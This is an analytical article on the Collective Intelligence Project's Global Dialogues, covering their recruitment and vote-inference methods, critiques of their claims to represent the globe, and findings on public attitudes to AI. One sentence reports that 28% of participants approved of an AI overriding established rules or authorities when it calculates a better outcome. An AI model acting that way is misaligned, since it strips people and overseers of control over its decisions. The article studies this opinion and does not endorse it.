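# The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues: Asking the World What It Wants from AI

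## What are the Global Dialogues, and what happens in a round?

The Global Dialogues are a series of online consultations about artificial intelligence, run by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an American nonprofit. In each round, about 1,000 people from some 60 countries answer multiple-choice questions, write short answers to open questions, and vote on other participants' answers. CIP finds participants through Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online studies, and holds the sessions on Remesh, a platform for conversations among large groups. It publishes the data and offers the results to AI companies and governments. In *Global Dialogues*, CIP argues that a small fraction of the people AI will affect now decide when to release models and what principles should govern them, and that this is likely to create blind spots.

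### From alignment assemblies to the Dialogues

Divya Siddarth, a political economist who had worked at Microsoft, and Saffron Huang, a former research engineer at DeepMind, founded CIP to work out how ordinary people could have a say in technologies like AI. In 2023 they persuaded the AI company Anthropic to help them run an "alignment assembly". TIME reported the following year that about 1,000 members of the public wrote a list of values for an ideal AI assistant, and Anthropic's researchers then tested whether those values could govern their chatbot, Claude. CIP held more assemblies in 2023 and 2024 with what it calls "committed audiences", organisations that promise in advance to take the results into account. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute all made that promise. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted the method for a national assembly on information integrity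 in March 2024.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) wanted to be able to repeat the Global Dialogues often and cheaply. According to its *2024 Annual Report*, an in-person deliberative poll, in which a sample of citizens meets to hear experts and discuss an issue, costs $1–2 million, and a global assembly costs more than $10 million. CIP estimated that its 2024 pilot, which put forty questions to 1,200 people in 68 countries and eight languages, cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much. The first dialogue centred on people's fears, dreams and hopes for a future with AI, according to CIP's *Global Dialogues on AI* (2025). CIP then launched the programme at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

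Siddarth is still executive director. Huang left in September 2024 to join Anthropic, though CIP still lists Huang on its team page as co-founder and secretary of the board. If that listing is current, a CIP board member works for a company CIP hopes to influence. The Dialogues seem to be mainly the work of Zarinah Agnew, who became CIP's research director in June 2024. In *The Global Representativeness Index*, Hadfield and Konya (2026) thank Agnew in particular for developing the project, its questionnaires and its partnerships, and do not mention Huang. Huang may have had an early role, having been at CIP for most of the year of the pilot.

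### The steps of a round

CIP begins by choosing a topic and assembling the questions. Some recur in every round, so CIP can track how trust in AI or AI's effects on daily life change over time. In others, participants read a scenario and say what an AI model or a government should do. Outside organisations can add their own questions or work with CIP to design a whole round around a decision they face.

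Most of what is known about the next steps comes from Prolific's case study, *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025). Translators and software put the questions into seven languages. Before the full launch of the first round, 20 people tried the questionnaire to check its length and the order of questions. Prolific then fills quotas by region in proportion to population, so Southeast Asia, with 8.5% of the world's people, gets 8.5% of the places. Where Prolific has many registered participants, it also divides a region's places by sex and country. Where it has few, anyone in the region can take a place until the places run out. A region can therefore fill its quota with a lopsided mix of countries, which affects whom the participants represent.

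The session takes about 30 minutes. Participants answer the multiple-choice questions, then reply to each open prompt in their own words. Remesh shows them a selection of other people's replies, machine-translated into their language, and they mark whether they agree. They also see pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer. When a reply has been translated, some disagreement may be with the wording of the translation. Remesh ranks the replies by the share of participants who agree, overall and within each segment (a group defined by a trait such as age, region or religion).

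Banks calls these sessions live, a term that *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) explains as it is used on Remesh. In a live dialogue, everyone takes part at once, and a moderator can change course. After each prompt, participants see how many people agreed with them and a representative set of replies. In an asynchronous dialogue, people take part on their own schedule and vote on earlier participants' replies, but they never see the group's results. Banks also describes Prolific's staff watching the quotas fill, reposting the study for groups that lag behind, and updating CIP twice a week. That sounds much more like asynchronous recruitment. If the dialogues themselves are asynchronous, participants would not see the group's results.

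A round takes one to two weeks from question design to first results. The Collective Intelligence Project then releases the data for anyone to use. In 2025 it ran a competition, the Global Dialogues Challenge, in which hundreds of people used the dataset to make games, research papers and benchmarks. One of the winners was an interactive atlas of how people in more than 40 countries perceive AI.

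### How Remesh estimates agreement

If 1,000 people each write one reply to a prompt, recording whether each person agrees with each reply would take about a million votes. Nobody can read 1,000 replies in half an hour, so almost all of those votes are missing. In a Remesh dataset from an American consultation on campus protests, 309 people cast 6,066 agree-or-disagree votes on 1,020 replies, according to *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026). That is about 20 votes per person, six per reply, and 2% of all possible votes. Recruiting more people does not raise the number of votes per reply, because each new person adds a reply as well as votes.

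Remesh fills in the other 98% with predictions, a step its developers call elicitation inference. Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, published a model for the purpose called STUMP. A language model first turns the text of each reply *j* into a list of numbers, e<sub>j</sub>, so that replies with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each participant *i* also gets a list of numbers, u<sub>i</sub>, which starts out random. In the simplified form that Lequeu and colleagues tested, the predicted chance that *i* agrees with *j* is

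σ(u<sub>i</sub> · W<sup>T</sup>e<sub>j</sub>)

where W is a table of weights that converts the language model's numbers into the same space as the participants', and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts u and W until the formula reproduces the votes people did cast. Two people who voted alike end up with similar numbers, and the model expects them to agree about replies that neither has seen. Remesh can then compute an agreement score for any reply from the completed table, for all participants or for one segment.

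Predicting votes reduces how many each person has to cast. Konya and Qiu's team found that the number needed from each person stays constant as the numbers of people and replies grow. But they measured how well the model predicts individual votes, and a model can do that fairly well while misjudging a whole group. Lequeu and colleagues tested for this problem. They trained several kinds of model on 70% of the votes from 14 consultations on three platforms, and used 15% to check the predictions. STUMP offered the best compromise between predicting single votes accurately and representing the whole group accurately. But no model kept 95% of the overall approval rates within the range that was plausible given the counted votes in any of the 14 consultations.

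The errors for groups were larger. For each reply in the three consultations with demographic data, two of them from Remesh, the researchers identified the group whose approval the model predicted least accurately. Even with the best method, a simpler method related to STUMP, the error for that group averaged about 22 percentage points. I would not assume the same figure applies to the Global Dialogues.

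The researchers had only a handful of held-out votes per reply to check against, so part of the 22 points is noise in those votes. They also trained their own copy of STUMP, without its adjustment for the question asked, and Remesh may well run something better today. Still, this was an independent test of the published method, and it suggests that segment scores are the least reliable part. Those scores can also affect ranking. CIP says it uses "bridging" methods, which favour replies that win support across groups. In the version that Konya and Schirch's team used, a reply's rank depends on its lowest score in any segment, so a bad estimate for one segment can push the reply far down the ranking.

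A round therefore produces two kinds of percentage. When CIP reports that 52% of participants picked an option in a multiple-choice question, that figure is a count of their answers. When it reports that 60% agree with a sentence someone wrote, most of that 60% is usually prediction. CIP occasionally gives something closer to a tally. Agnew, writing about people who felt that a chatbot had understood them, lists replies with notes such as "49 participants agreed". The 49 is hard to interpret without the number who saw the reply and disagreed, but it suggests that some replies collect dozens of real votes.

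### A worked example: 10% against 74%

GD8, the eighth round, asked people to choose between a society that guarantees everyone a job and one that guarantees everyone an income, and asked those who preferred jobs to explain why. One participant wrote that a guaranteed income can lead to dullness, violence caused by boredom and idleness, and a loss of meaning. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports 10% agreement with this statement among Buddhist participants and 74% among participants in Western Asia.

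Read literally, the figures mean that one in ten Buddhists agree, compared with about three in four people in Western Asia. That would be a striking difference in how people moralise about work, even among those who reach the same conclusion about jobs. But CIP's example of divergence oddly compares a religion with a region, and CIP seems to have taken the lowest and highest scores from a long list of segments. With enough small segments, the two extremes will be far apart even if opinion varies little.

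Another difficulty is that CIP's article does not give the segment sizes. If each segment had 30 people and all of them voted on the statement, chance alone could put the Buddhist figure anywhere from about 3% to 26%, and the Western Asian one from about 56% to 86%. These ranges are far enough apart that chance would not explain the gap. But not everyone voted on the statement. About 540 people preferred jobs, and if 30 of them were Buddhist, a reply that drew 50 votes would have had about three from Buddhists, so the 10% figure would rest almost entirely on the model's estimates.

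CIP quotes three more similar replies, on drink, drugs, addiction and laziness, and Buddhist agreement with each is low, at 10% to 19%. These replies add less support than they seem to, because the model is built to give similar scores to similar sentences. If both ends of the original 64-point gap were off by the 22 points that Lequeu and colleagues found, and both errors exaggerated the gap, the true gap would be about 20 points. The direction of the gap may well be right, but its size deserves little trust until someone asks a few hundred Buddhists about the statement in an ordinary survey.

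### The rounds so far

Hadfield and Konya give the figures for the first seven rounds, and CIP those for GD8.

| Round | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| GD1 | 1,280 | about 60 |
| GD2 | 1,105 | about 55 |
| GD3 | 971 | 63 |
| GD4 | 1,050 | 57 |
| GD5 | 1,057 | about 60 |
| GD6 | 1,037 | about 60 |
| GD7 | 1,022 | 65 |
| GD8 | 1,041 | 64 |

CIP had run five rounds by September 2025, about one every two months. The first was on hopes and fears, and later topics included AI personality, intimate relationships between people and AI, and end-of-life care. GD8, on work and the wealth that AI creates, appears to be the latest round with published results. CIP ran it with the Windfall Trust.

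The counts for GD1 to GD7 add up to 7,522. CIP has spoken of over 6,000 people in seven rounds, which is true but lower than it needed to be. In its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, CIP claims over 10,000 participants in six dialogues that year, but the table shows only 6,500 for GD1 to GD6 and 6,242 for GD2 to GD7. Perhaps CIP included other consultations, or people who started a session and dropped out. It offers no breakdown, so the published counts are the better ones to use. CIP and Prolific also cite "more than 70 countries", which is higher than the figure for any single round here and makes sense only as a total across rounds.

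CIP calls the data longitudinal because it repeats the tracking questions, but it has surveyed a new sample of people in each round. If trust in chatbots rises between two rounds, people may have changed their minds, or Prolific may have recruited more trusting people. A panel, in which the same people are surveyed again, would help to separate these explanations. CIP said it would introduce panels in 2026, but in its account of GD8 it describes a single sample of 1,041 people and does not mention a panel.

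### Is this deliberation?

CIP says the Dialogues differ from conventional polls because they surface "considered judgments after exposure to tradeoffs, disagreement, and collective reasoning". Half an hour is a short time for all that, especially with dozens of questions to answer. Participants do see other people's reasons, which ordinary polls don't offer, and writing out their own probably takes more thought than ticking a box. But they cannot reply to one another, question an expert or try to persuade anyone. Konya and Schirch's team acknowledge that people on Remesh never directly interact or get to know one another, but regard this as a deliberate choice that reduces bias.

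The same team offers the closest thing to evidence that the format changes minds. In 2023 they used Remesh with more than 1,500 Americans per topic to develop rules for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Before and after some sessions, they asked whether the public has insights that could usefully guide AI assistants, and the share answering yes rose every time. Support for the finished policy also rose each time after people had gone through it clause by clause. Konya and colleagues call this "basic evidence", which seems fair because they report no comparison group that skipped the exchange, and people who have just given their views on AI may think better of the public's views for that reason alone. Those sessions also spent time teaching participants about the issue. CIP could easily run a similar test in a Global Dialogue by asking one question at the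 start and again at the end, but it cites no such result for its claim.

*‘Generative CI’ through Collective Response Systems* (Ovadya, 2023), which predates the programme, describes tools of this type more modestly, as a complement to deeper deliberation or an option where that is not possible. Deeper deliberation is probably not possible with 1,000 people across 60 countries every two months. On the present evidence, a Global Dialogue is a survey in which people also read and judge one another's reasons, and its results are closer to first reactions than to the conclusions of a citizens' assembly.

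In a comment on CIP's review of 2025, Brian Charlebois objected that the organisers control which topics come up, who takes part and how the sessions run, and that people who would never join a structured dialogue go unheard. Charlebois was promoting a rival project, an uncurated database of opinions, but the complaint does not depend on it. Konya and Schirch's team list much the same weakness in their own process, since facilitators choose the prompts and background material and can damage its legitimacy if they are biased or ignorant. CIP's partners can propose questions, and its open data let outsiders check how it interprets the answers, but participants see the agenda only after CIP has settled it.

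## Whom do the participants represent?

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, a summary of the first seven rounds, describes the participants as "a representative sample of the globe". When a reader of its blog asked about methods, the organization replied that it had surveyed a "stratified representative sample". The Index reports that 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least once a month. Unless the sample is representative, this figure describes people who take surveys on Prolific rather than people in general.

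Evan Hadfield, who works at CIP, and Andrew Konya, who co-founded Remesh, published the most thorough test of the claim in February 2026. Their affiliations gave them reasons to hope for a good result, so the mostly poor scores they reported are easier to believe.

### How the index works

Hadfield and Konya divide the world's population into strata, such as women aged 26 to 35 in Kenya. For each stratum *i*, q<sub>i</sub> is its share of the population and p<sub>i</sub> is its share of the sample. The Global Representativeness Index (GRI) is

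GRI = 1 − ½ Σ|p<sub>i</sub> − q<sub>i</sub>|

The sum is the total of the gaps between sample and population. Halving it avoids counting each misplaced person twice, once in a stratum with too many people and once in a stratum with too few. A GRI of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the sample and population have no stratum in common.

Suppose three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a population, but 70%, 20% and 10% of the 1,000 participants in a survey. The gaps are 20, 10 and 10 percentage points. Half their sum is 20 points, so the GRI is 1 − 0.20, or 0.80, and 200 of the participants would have to come from a different group for the sample to match the population.

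Analysts can correct for this by weighting. Each person in the third group counts double, for example, and each person in the first group counts for about 0.7. But the result then leans more heavily on fewer people, which makes it less precise. The design effect measures the cost:

Σ q<sub>i</sub>² / p<sub>i</sub> = 0.25/0.70 + 0.09/0.20 + 0.04/0.10 ≈ 1.21

Dividing 1,000 by 1.21 gives an effective sample size of about 830, so the weighted survey is as precise as a simple random sample of that size.

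Samples with the same GRI can differ enormously in precision. If the shares were 70%, 29% and 1%, the GRI would still be 0.80, but ten people would have to represent a fifth of the population. The design effect would be about 4.7 and the effective sample size about 214. If those ten people were replaced with ten from the second group, the GRI would again be 0.80, but the effective sample size would rise to about 970, because the calculation leaves out any group with no participants. The survey would then be very precise about 80% of the population and provide no information about the rest. An effective sample size is therefore meaningful only alongside a description of who is missing.

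### The scores

Over GD1 to GD7, the mean GRI was 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent and 0.60 for country. For country, gender and age combined, it was 0.34, which is "poor" (below 0.4) on Hadfield and Konya's scale. At that score, about two-thirds of the sample would have to be in different demographic groups to match the world's population.

Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because 1,000 people cannot fill all 2,699 combinations of country, gender and age group. Hadfield and Konya simulated samples of 1,000 that a recruiter had allocated as well as possible, and these scored 0.79 on average. The Dialogues reach about 43% of that ceiling. A fair target would be somewhat lower than 0.79, since no real recruiter could find exactly the right person in every country. But sample size explains much less of the shortfall for the combination of country and religion, where the ceiling is 0.94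 and the Dialogues averaged 0.50.

Prolific's regional quotas explain why the score drops from continents to countries. The score of only 0.76 for the United Nations' 22 subregions is harder to explain. If Prolific had filled population-based quotas for those subregions, the score would be close to 1. Either Prolific's regions are broader than the UN's or it didn't fill some quotas. Both explanations fit poorly with Banks's description of the sample as "genuinely globally representative".

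The latest round, GD8, did worse, scoring 0.296 for country, gender and age on the Collective Intelligence Project's newer scorecard, the lowest of any round. The scorecard lists 904 participants in GD8, but CIP's article on the round reports 1,041. The scorecard does not explain the difference.

The average effective sample for country, gender and age was 189, from about 1,075 participants. The average design effect of 3.04 would alone reduce the sample to about 350. The effective sample is smaller than that because Hadfield and Konya first drop everyone who does not match a stratum in the UN's population data. Judging from their averages, they seem to drop nearly half the participants.

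This number is surprisingly large, since any adult with a known country, gender and age should belong to some stratum. Missing answers might explain it, or differences in how CIP and the UN write country names, but Hadfield and Konya do not discuss the cause. People who match no stratum also lower the GRI, so if some are unmatched only because their country's name is written differently, the published scores understate how representative the sample is.

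Empty strata have the opposite effect. At least 1,600 of the 2,699 strata must have no participants in a typical round, and weighting cannot make up for their absence. Many of these strata are tiny, such as older men in small island states, but the 189 applies only to the part of the world that the survey reached.

With an effective sample of 189, the margin of error on a percentage near 50% is about 7 points either way, compared with 3 points for a random sample of 1,000. Weighting by country and by urban or rural residence reduces the effective sample to about 96 and widens the margin to 10 points, because the survey reaches so few rural people. An unweighted count of answers avoids this loss of precision but doesn't correct for who took part, so it describes the participants without showing how closely they resemble everyone else.

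### A comparison with the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey has asked people around the world about their beliefs since 1981. Hadfield and Konya applied the GRI to its seven waves, which averaged about 57,600 people in 40 countries. The survey's mean GRI for country, gender and age was 0.195, well below the Dialogues' 0.34, but its effective sample was 5,695, about thirty times that of the Dialogues.

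The Dialogues do better on the first measure because they recruit from nearly 60 countries and give populous regions more places. The World Values Survey covers fewer countries and interviews roughly as many people in a small country as in a large one, so its sample is less like the world's population. It does better on the second measure because it interviews more than 1,000 people per country, which includes enough young men or older women to weight them without much noise. That precision applies only to the countries it covered, as in the example with a missing group.

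The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Representativeness Index* website also compares the two surveys on other traits. Its figures are averages across rounds, including GD8 but not GD7.

| Trait | Global Dialogues | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Continent | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Religion | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Age group | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Urban or rural | 0.63 | 0.85 |
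| Country | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The Dialogues are more representative in geography and religion than in age and urban or rural residence, both of which matter in a survey about technology. The urban-rural comparison has only two categories, so a score of 0.63 implies that the share of rural participants is about 37 percentage points too low.

Hadfield and Konya explain in their paper that the World Values Survey uses probability sampling, in which researchers select people at random from the population. The Dialogues depend on people who have signed up to an online platform. The Collective Intelligence Project therefore gets the two surveys nearly backwards when it concludes on its results page that "Deliberate design outperforms convenience sampling." The GRI does not take random selection into account, so the survey with the stronger method of choosing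 individuals can still get the lower score.

A less ambitious survey can do well on both measures. Afrobarometer interviewed 53,444 people in 39 African countries between 2021 and 2023. Compared with those countries' population, it scored 0.53 for country, gender and age, with an effective sample of about 16,000. Anyone who mainly wants to know what Africans think about AI would do better to add questions to a survey like that, though the answers would take much longer.

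### Who joins a paid panel

Even a GRI of 1 would not make a sample representative in the sense most readers have in mind, because the index only compares the sizes of groups. A survey with the right number of people in every group would score perfectly even if all its Nigerian women in their forties worked in software. Hadfield and Konya acknowledge that results can be biased despite a high score when the people within a group are not randomly selected.

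That sort of bias is likely here because participants need a reliable internet connection, a Prolific account and a willingness to answer questions for money. In its account of GD8, the Collective Intelligence Project says that participants skew young, urban and digitally engaged, with 67% of them under 35, and that 98% encounter AI systems at least weekly. It also says that for most of the world the debate about whether AI will affect the economy is "already settled", but a survey of people who earn money online is poor evidence for that.

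The Sentience Institute, an American research nonprofit, measured how much the choice of panel matters in the United States. In November and December 2024 it put the same questions about AI to 1,510 people from Prolific and 1,099 from panels run by Ipsos and other polling companies. The Prolific group, recruited through the platform's "representative sample" option, resembled the census on age and sex. But 64% of them had had a conversation with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos group. In the Prolific group 16% had no experience with robots or AI, compared with 48% in the Ipsos group.

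After weighting both groups to the census, the researchers also found statistically significant differences in opinion on 82% of the questions. The Prolific group saw less risk in AI, and 57% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos group. With more than 1,000 people in each group, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and a nine-point gap would not overturn most conclusions. The Ipsos group approximates the public better, but still imperfectly, because it also came from panels.

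More worrying for the Dialogues, age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained little or none of these gaps. The researchers tested these traits on six combined measures of attitudes to AI. On two measures, the traits explained less than 8% of the gap. On the other four, they predicted a gap in the opposite direction. People on Prolific differ in some other way that has not been identified, so neither weighting nor recruiting the right number of people in every stratum would correct for it.

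Konya had already found a bigger gap in *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed about 600 Americans recruited through Prolific and matched to the population on gender, age and political party. Only 19% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in a 2023 Pew Research Center poll, and 29% were more excited than concerned, compared with Pew's 10%. The surveys took place at different times, but it is hard to believe that American opinion shifted by 33 points in between.

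Both comparisons suggest that the Dialogues overstate how much people use AI and how positively they feel about it. Both are American, though, and the bias could well be larger elsewhere. Someone on Prolific is a bit unusual even in a country where most people are online, and may belong to a small, well-educated minority where many people have no reliable connection.

This could also explain why 80% of GD8's participants in Sub-Saharan Africa think AI's benefits are likely to reach their region. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests that this optimism may come from experience with technologies that leapfrogged older infrastructure. It may also come from surveying people who already earn money online. The published results cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a few hundred face-to-face interviews in one or two of these countries would help a great deal.

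### Whose questions are they?

Even a representative sample could give misleading answers to questions that make more sense in some places than in others. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI and reflected on their own pilot survey in six countries. They concluded that such surveys are vulnerable to Western assumptions, especially in how they present ethical concepts and social values. Only six of the 44 papers had an author from the Global South, and in 38 the researchers designed the questions without feedback from participants. Fourteen papers claimed to have representative samples but used the term inconsistently.

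The team mentions CIP's earlier work with Anthropic as an example of a survey built on the assumption that it can capture diverse perspectives. The team did not examine the Global Dialogues, which CIP had yet to launch publicly, and a count of authors' nationalities does not show that any particular question misled anyone. Still, GD8 illustrates the concern. CIP introduces the round with an OpenAI proposal for a public wealth fund, an American congressional candidate's plan for an AI dividend and an American campaign for tax reform. The choice between guaranteed jobs and guaranteed incomes is natural in Washington or San Francisco, but it is less clear what a guaranteed job means to someone who lives off a family farm or a market stall.

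CIP has a partial defence, because participants can explain themselves in their own words. People who were undecided between jobs and incomes wrote that they needed both security and a sense of purpose, and one such reply got 72% agreement, more than the leading replies on either side. An ordinary poll would have recorded these people as "don't know". But objecting to a question is harder than answering it, particularly in a paid survey with a time limit. Tahaei and colleagues recommend designing surveys with the communities they are about. CIP could try a cheap version of this by asking a few dozen people from each region which questions about AI they would ask the world, and building a round from their suggestions.

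### What CIP's reply covers

At the end of its account of GD8, the Collective Intelligence Project describes the round as "a structured global dialogue" and not a nationally representative opinion poll. It says it wanted an overview of regional patterns that could inform policy discussions, and did not aim for statistical precision at the country level. It also publishes GRI scores for its rounds, which few surveys do. The GD8 description is much more careful than the one in the Index, but it only addresses whether the sample represents individual countries such as Kenya or Brazil. It does not withdraw the claim to represent the globe, which the age, urban and panel biases affect just as much.

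The reply works well for some uses of the data. An AI company that wants to hear concerns its staff have overlooked needs a wide variety of people, and participants from 64 countries provide that whatever their exact proportions. That variety is also enough for collecting reasons or finding proposals to test in a larger survey. When one answer is far more popular than another among participants, it is probably more popular worldwide too. In GD8, 57% of participants chose free public services for their community if AI automated many jobs, and 10% chose cash. The panel would have to be extremely unrepresentative for the world to prefer cash.

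The evidence for regional patterns is weaker, even though CIP names finding them as a purpose. A round includes about 85 people from Southeast Asia. If they were a random sample of the region, the margin of error would be around 11 points, and they may come disproportionately from one or two countries. A 10-point difference between two regions could easily be noise.

The reply does not justify claims about what share of humanity does or believes something, especially claims about AI use. For example, a panel of young, urban internet users would inflate the share of people who turn to AI for emotional support every month, which was reported as 67%.

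Changes over time fall in between. Biases that every round shares largely cancel out when CIP compares rounds, and most GRI scores are fairly stable. But the score for age group rose from 0.66 in GD1 to 0.76 in GD6, then fell to 0.70 in GD8. These changes in age representation alone could shift measured trust or optimism by a few points, so CIP should weight its trend lines by age before drawing strong conclusions from them.

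## What have people said about AI?

The participants skew young, urban and online, so large gaps between their answers are more informative than exact percentages. Broadly, they like what AI does for them personally, expect it to make good jobs scarcer, and want to make the final decision when it acts for them.

### Hopes, fears and daily use

In GD1, people described their hopes and fears about AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025 lists themes that recurred across that year's dialogues, but not how many people held each view. For example, people worried about fairness and misinformation, and wanted explanations and a way to challenge decisions. The earliest percentages, from Banks, cover the first three rounds. About half of participants used AI daily by choice, and 71% felt it had already made their lives better.

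Participants in the 2025 Index also worried about work. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) reports that 53% expected AI to improve their community's well-being and 23% expected it to do harm. But only 28% thought it would make good jobs easier to find, while 55% thought it would make them harder to find. Three-quarters of employees said they had to use AI at work at least weekly. CIP adds that the more people use AI, the more they fear its effect on the economy. Overall totals cannot show this because they don't compare the fears of heavy and light users.

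The Index also overstates what its data show about beliefs. After talking to AI, 44.5% of participants felt more certain of their views and 4.8% felt less certain, which CIP takes as evidence that AI reinforces beliefs more powerfully than social media does. But people also become more certain when they look something up and turn out to be right. To tell whether that happened here, CIP would need to know what participants believed and whether it was true.

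In the review of 2025, 13.7% of participants said that someone they knew had had deeply concerning or reality-distorting interactions with AI. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the share of people who had such interactions could be much lower. If each participant knew 50 people well enough to notice, a rate of about 0.3% among those acquaintances would produce that result, though even 0.3% would be a lot of people worldwide.

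The Collective Intelligence Project ran one dialogue with the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to study animal communication. They asked more than 1,000 people in 67 countries about understanding other species, and seven in ten wanted to know what animals think and feel.

### Do people trust chatbots more than their representatives?

The Index's best-known claim is that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The number seems to come from a simpler result in GD4. Slachmuijlder's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of 1,052 participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials. Banks puts the figures at 58% and 30%.

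So more people trust chatbots than trust their representatives. This differs from the Index's claim, because someone who trusts both equally is counted in the 58% who trust chatbots but does not trust chatbots more. In the GD4 figures, the share who trust a chatbot but not their representatives could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusts representatives also trusts chatbots, to 58%, if nobody trusts both. It would be about 42% if the two kinds of trust were unrelated.

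The Index's claim could still be true, since some people trust both but trust the chatbot more, and others distrust both but distrust the politician more. CIP could settle this by using its open data to count how many people gave their chatbot the higher rating, but its articles don't report that count.

CIP's review of 2025 gives a third version, in which 58% of participants thought AI could decide things for them better than their local representatives do. This is almost certainly a mistake. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* puts agreement at 38% across GD3, GD4 and GD6 combined, and later rounds gave nearly the same result. Someone probably attached the trust figure to the wrong question. CIP may have asked a separate question about *local* representatives, but that one word is unlikely to add 20 points. CIP doesn't name the round the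 58% came from, so 38% is the figure to use.

Even the 38% figure has been easy to misread. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) wrote in *A global snapshot of trust and AI* that "the global public consistently reported" that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his co-author Sorota repeated the claim in the New York Times (*This Is No Way to Rule a Country*), and the blog *TALES FROM THE ATTIC* (2025) passed it on. Yet every published figure for this question, apart from the review's stray 58%, shows that most participants did not agree. Many were presumably neutral, since in GD8 38% agreed and 28% disagreed with a version about AI's impact on their lives.

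The gap between trust in chatbots and trust in their makers is better supported, at about 55% to 34% in the Index. Its size is harder to interpret because CIP worded the two questions differently. It asked whether chatbots "act in your best interests" and whether AI companies "do what is right". A chatbot serves someone's interests if it helps them write a good job application, but doing what is right covers much more, including how a company treats its workers and uses people's data. Chatbots can be compared more directly with faith or community leaders, because CIP used the same wording for both. Agnew reports 56.6% trust in chatbots and 44.2% in those leaders.

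### What would people let AI decide?

Many people who think AI could make better decisions than elected representatives still don't want it to decide for them. The Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about democracy in GD9, the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. It found that 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, fewer than the 8.4% who wanted another person to. About half (49.7%) wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they made the decisions themselves.

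Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% of respondents said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. People were more open to AI helping them argue their own side. 30.6% would let it generate their arguments, though only 9.5% would send it to a meeting in their place.

Participants in GD6 were similarly cautious about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or transferring money. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten of just over 1,000 participants preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics, even if that makes the agents slower. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step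 in when it makes an error.

The first of these results is more useful to a developer because the question included a drawback. Participants gave up nothing by saying they wanted a person on hand, so it would be strange if many had refused. Still, "slower" could mean two seconds or two days, and hardly anyone in GD6 had let AI handle their money. CIP could learn more by varying the delay and seeing when people stop wanting to be asked.

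In the 2025 review, 28% of respondents agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it "calculates a better outcome". Some of them may have assumed that the outcome really would be better, which is hard to know in practice.

### Emotional support and the consciousness question

The Index reports that 67% of respondents use AI for emotional support monthly, 43% weekly and 15% daily. The weekly and daily figures match those for GD4, so they probably come from that one round of about 1,050 people. CIP's article on these results also describes people turning to AI for "emotional support or personal issues". If the question was that broad, it would cover asking how to handle a row with a landlord as well as seeking comfort after a death.

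People approve less of relationships with AI as they become more intimate. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 54% of participants find AI companions acceptable for lonely people, 17% find AI romantic partners acceptable, and 11% would consider one themselves. Slachmuijlder adds that most participants do not believe AI genuinely cares about them. Many seem to use it for comfort while understanding what it is.

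CIP's claim that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious rests on a question about whether people had ever felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Of 1,023 people, 36.3% said yes. The question covers two things but allows only one answer, so someone who felt that a chatbot had understood why they were upset should say yes, even if they are certain it has no inner life. The result therefore doesn't show how many people had consciousness in mind.

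The word "seemed" is a problem too, because a ventriloquist's dummy can seem alive to an audience that knows it is wood. The question also asks about any moment in the past, so it doesn't measure what people believe now.

The explanations Agnew quotes suggest that many people were thinking of the AI's competence. One participant wrote that the AI "was able to give the feedback I expected", and another that it selected the tasks they needed. Neither explanation gives much reason to think that a machine has experiences.

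Agnew also asked what would convince people that an AI was conscious. 58.3% said they would be persuaded by spontaneous questions that suggest curiosity, 54.3% by learning over time, and 36.5% by statements of empathy. Agnew concludes that people judge consciousness by sophisticated behaviour more than by what an AI says about emotions. But 49.5% said they would find it convincing if an AI discussed its own goals, which is also only something the AI says. People may also be poor at predicting what would change their minds.

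More direct questions give very different results. Slachmuijlder reports that three in ten GD4 participants had at some point thought their chatbot might be self-aware. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI Conscious?* describes a separate survey in which two-thirds of respondents attributed some degree of consciousness to tools like ChatGPT. "Some degree" is a low bar, and the samples differ, but the range from 30% to 67% shows that any one of these numbers is weak evidence of what people believe. CIP should ask about understanding and consciousness separately, and ask what people believe today.

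### Children and older people

Participants want AI to teach children without becoming their friend. In the Index, 80.7% see AI as a valuable educational tool, but 87.4% fear that children will become emotionally dependent on it, and 73.1% support actively discouraging attachment. These views are consistent, and the majorities are large enough that they would probably appear in a better sample too.

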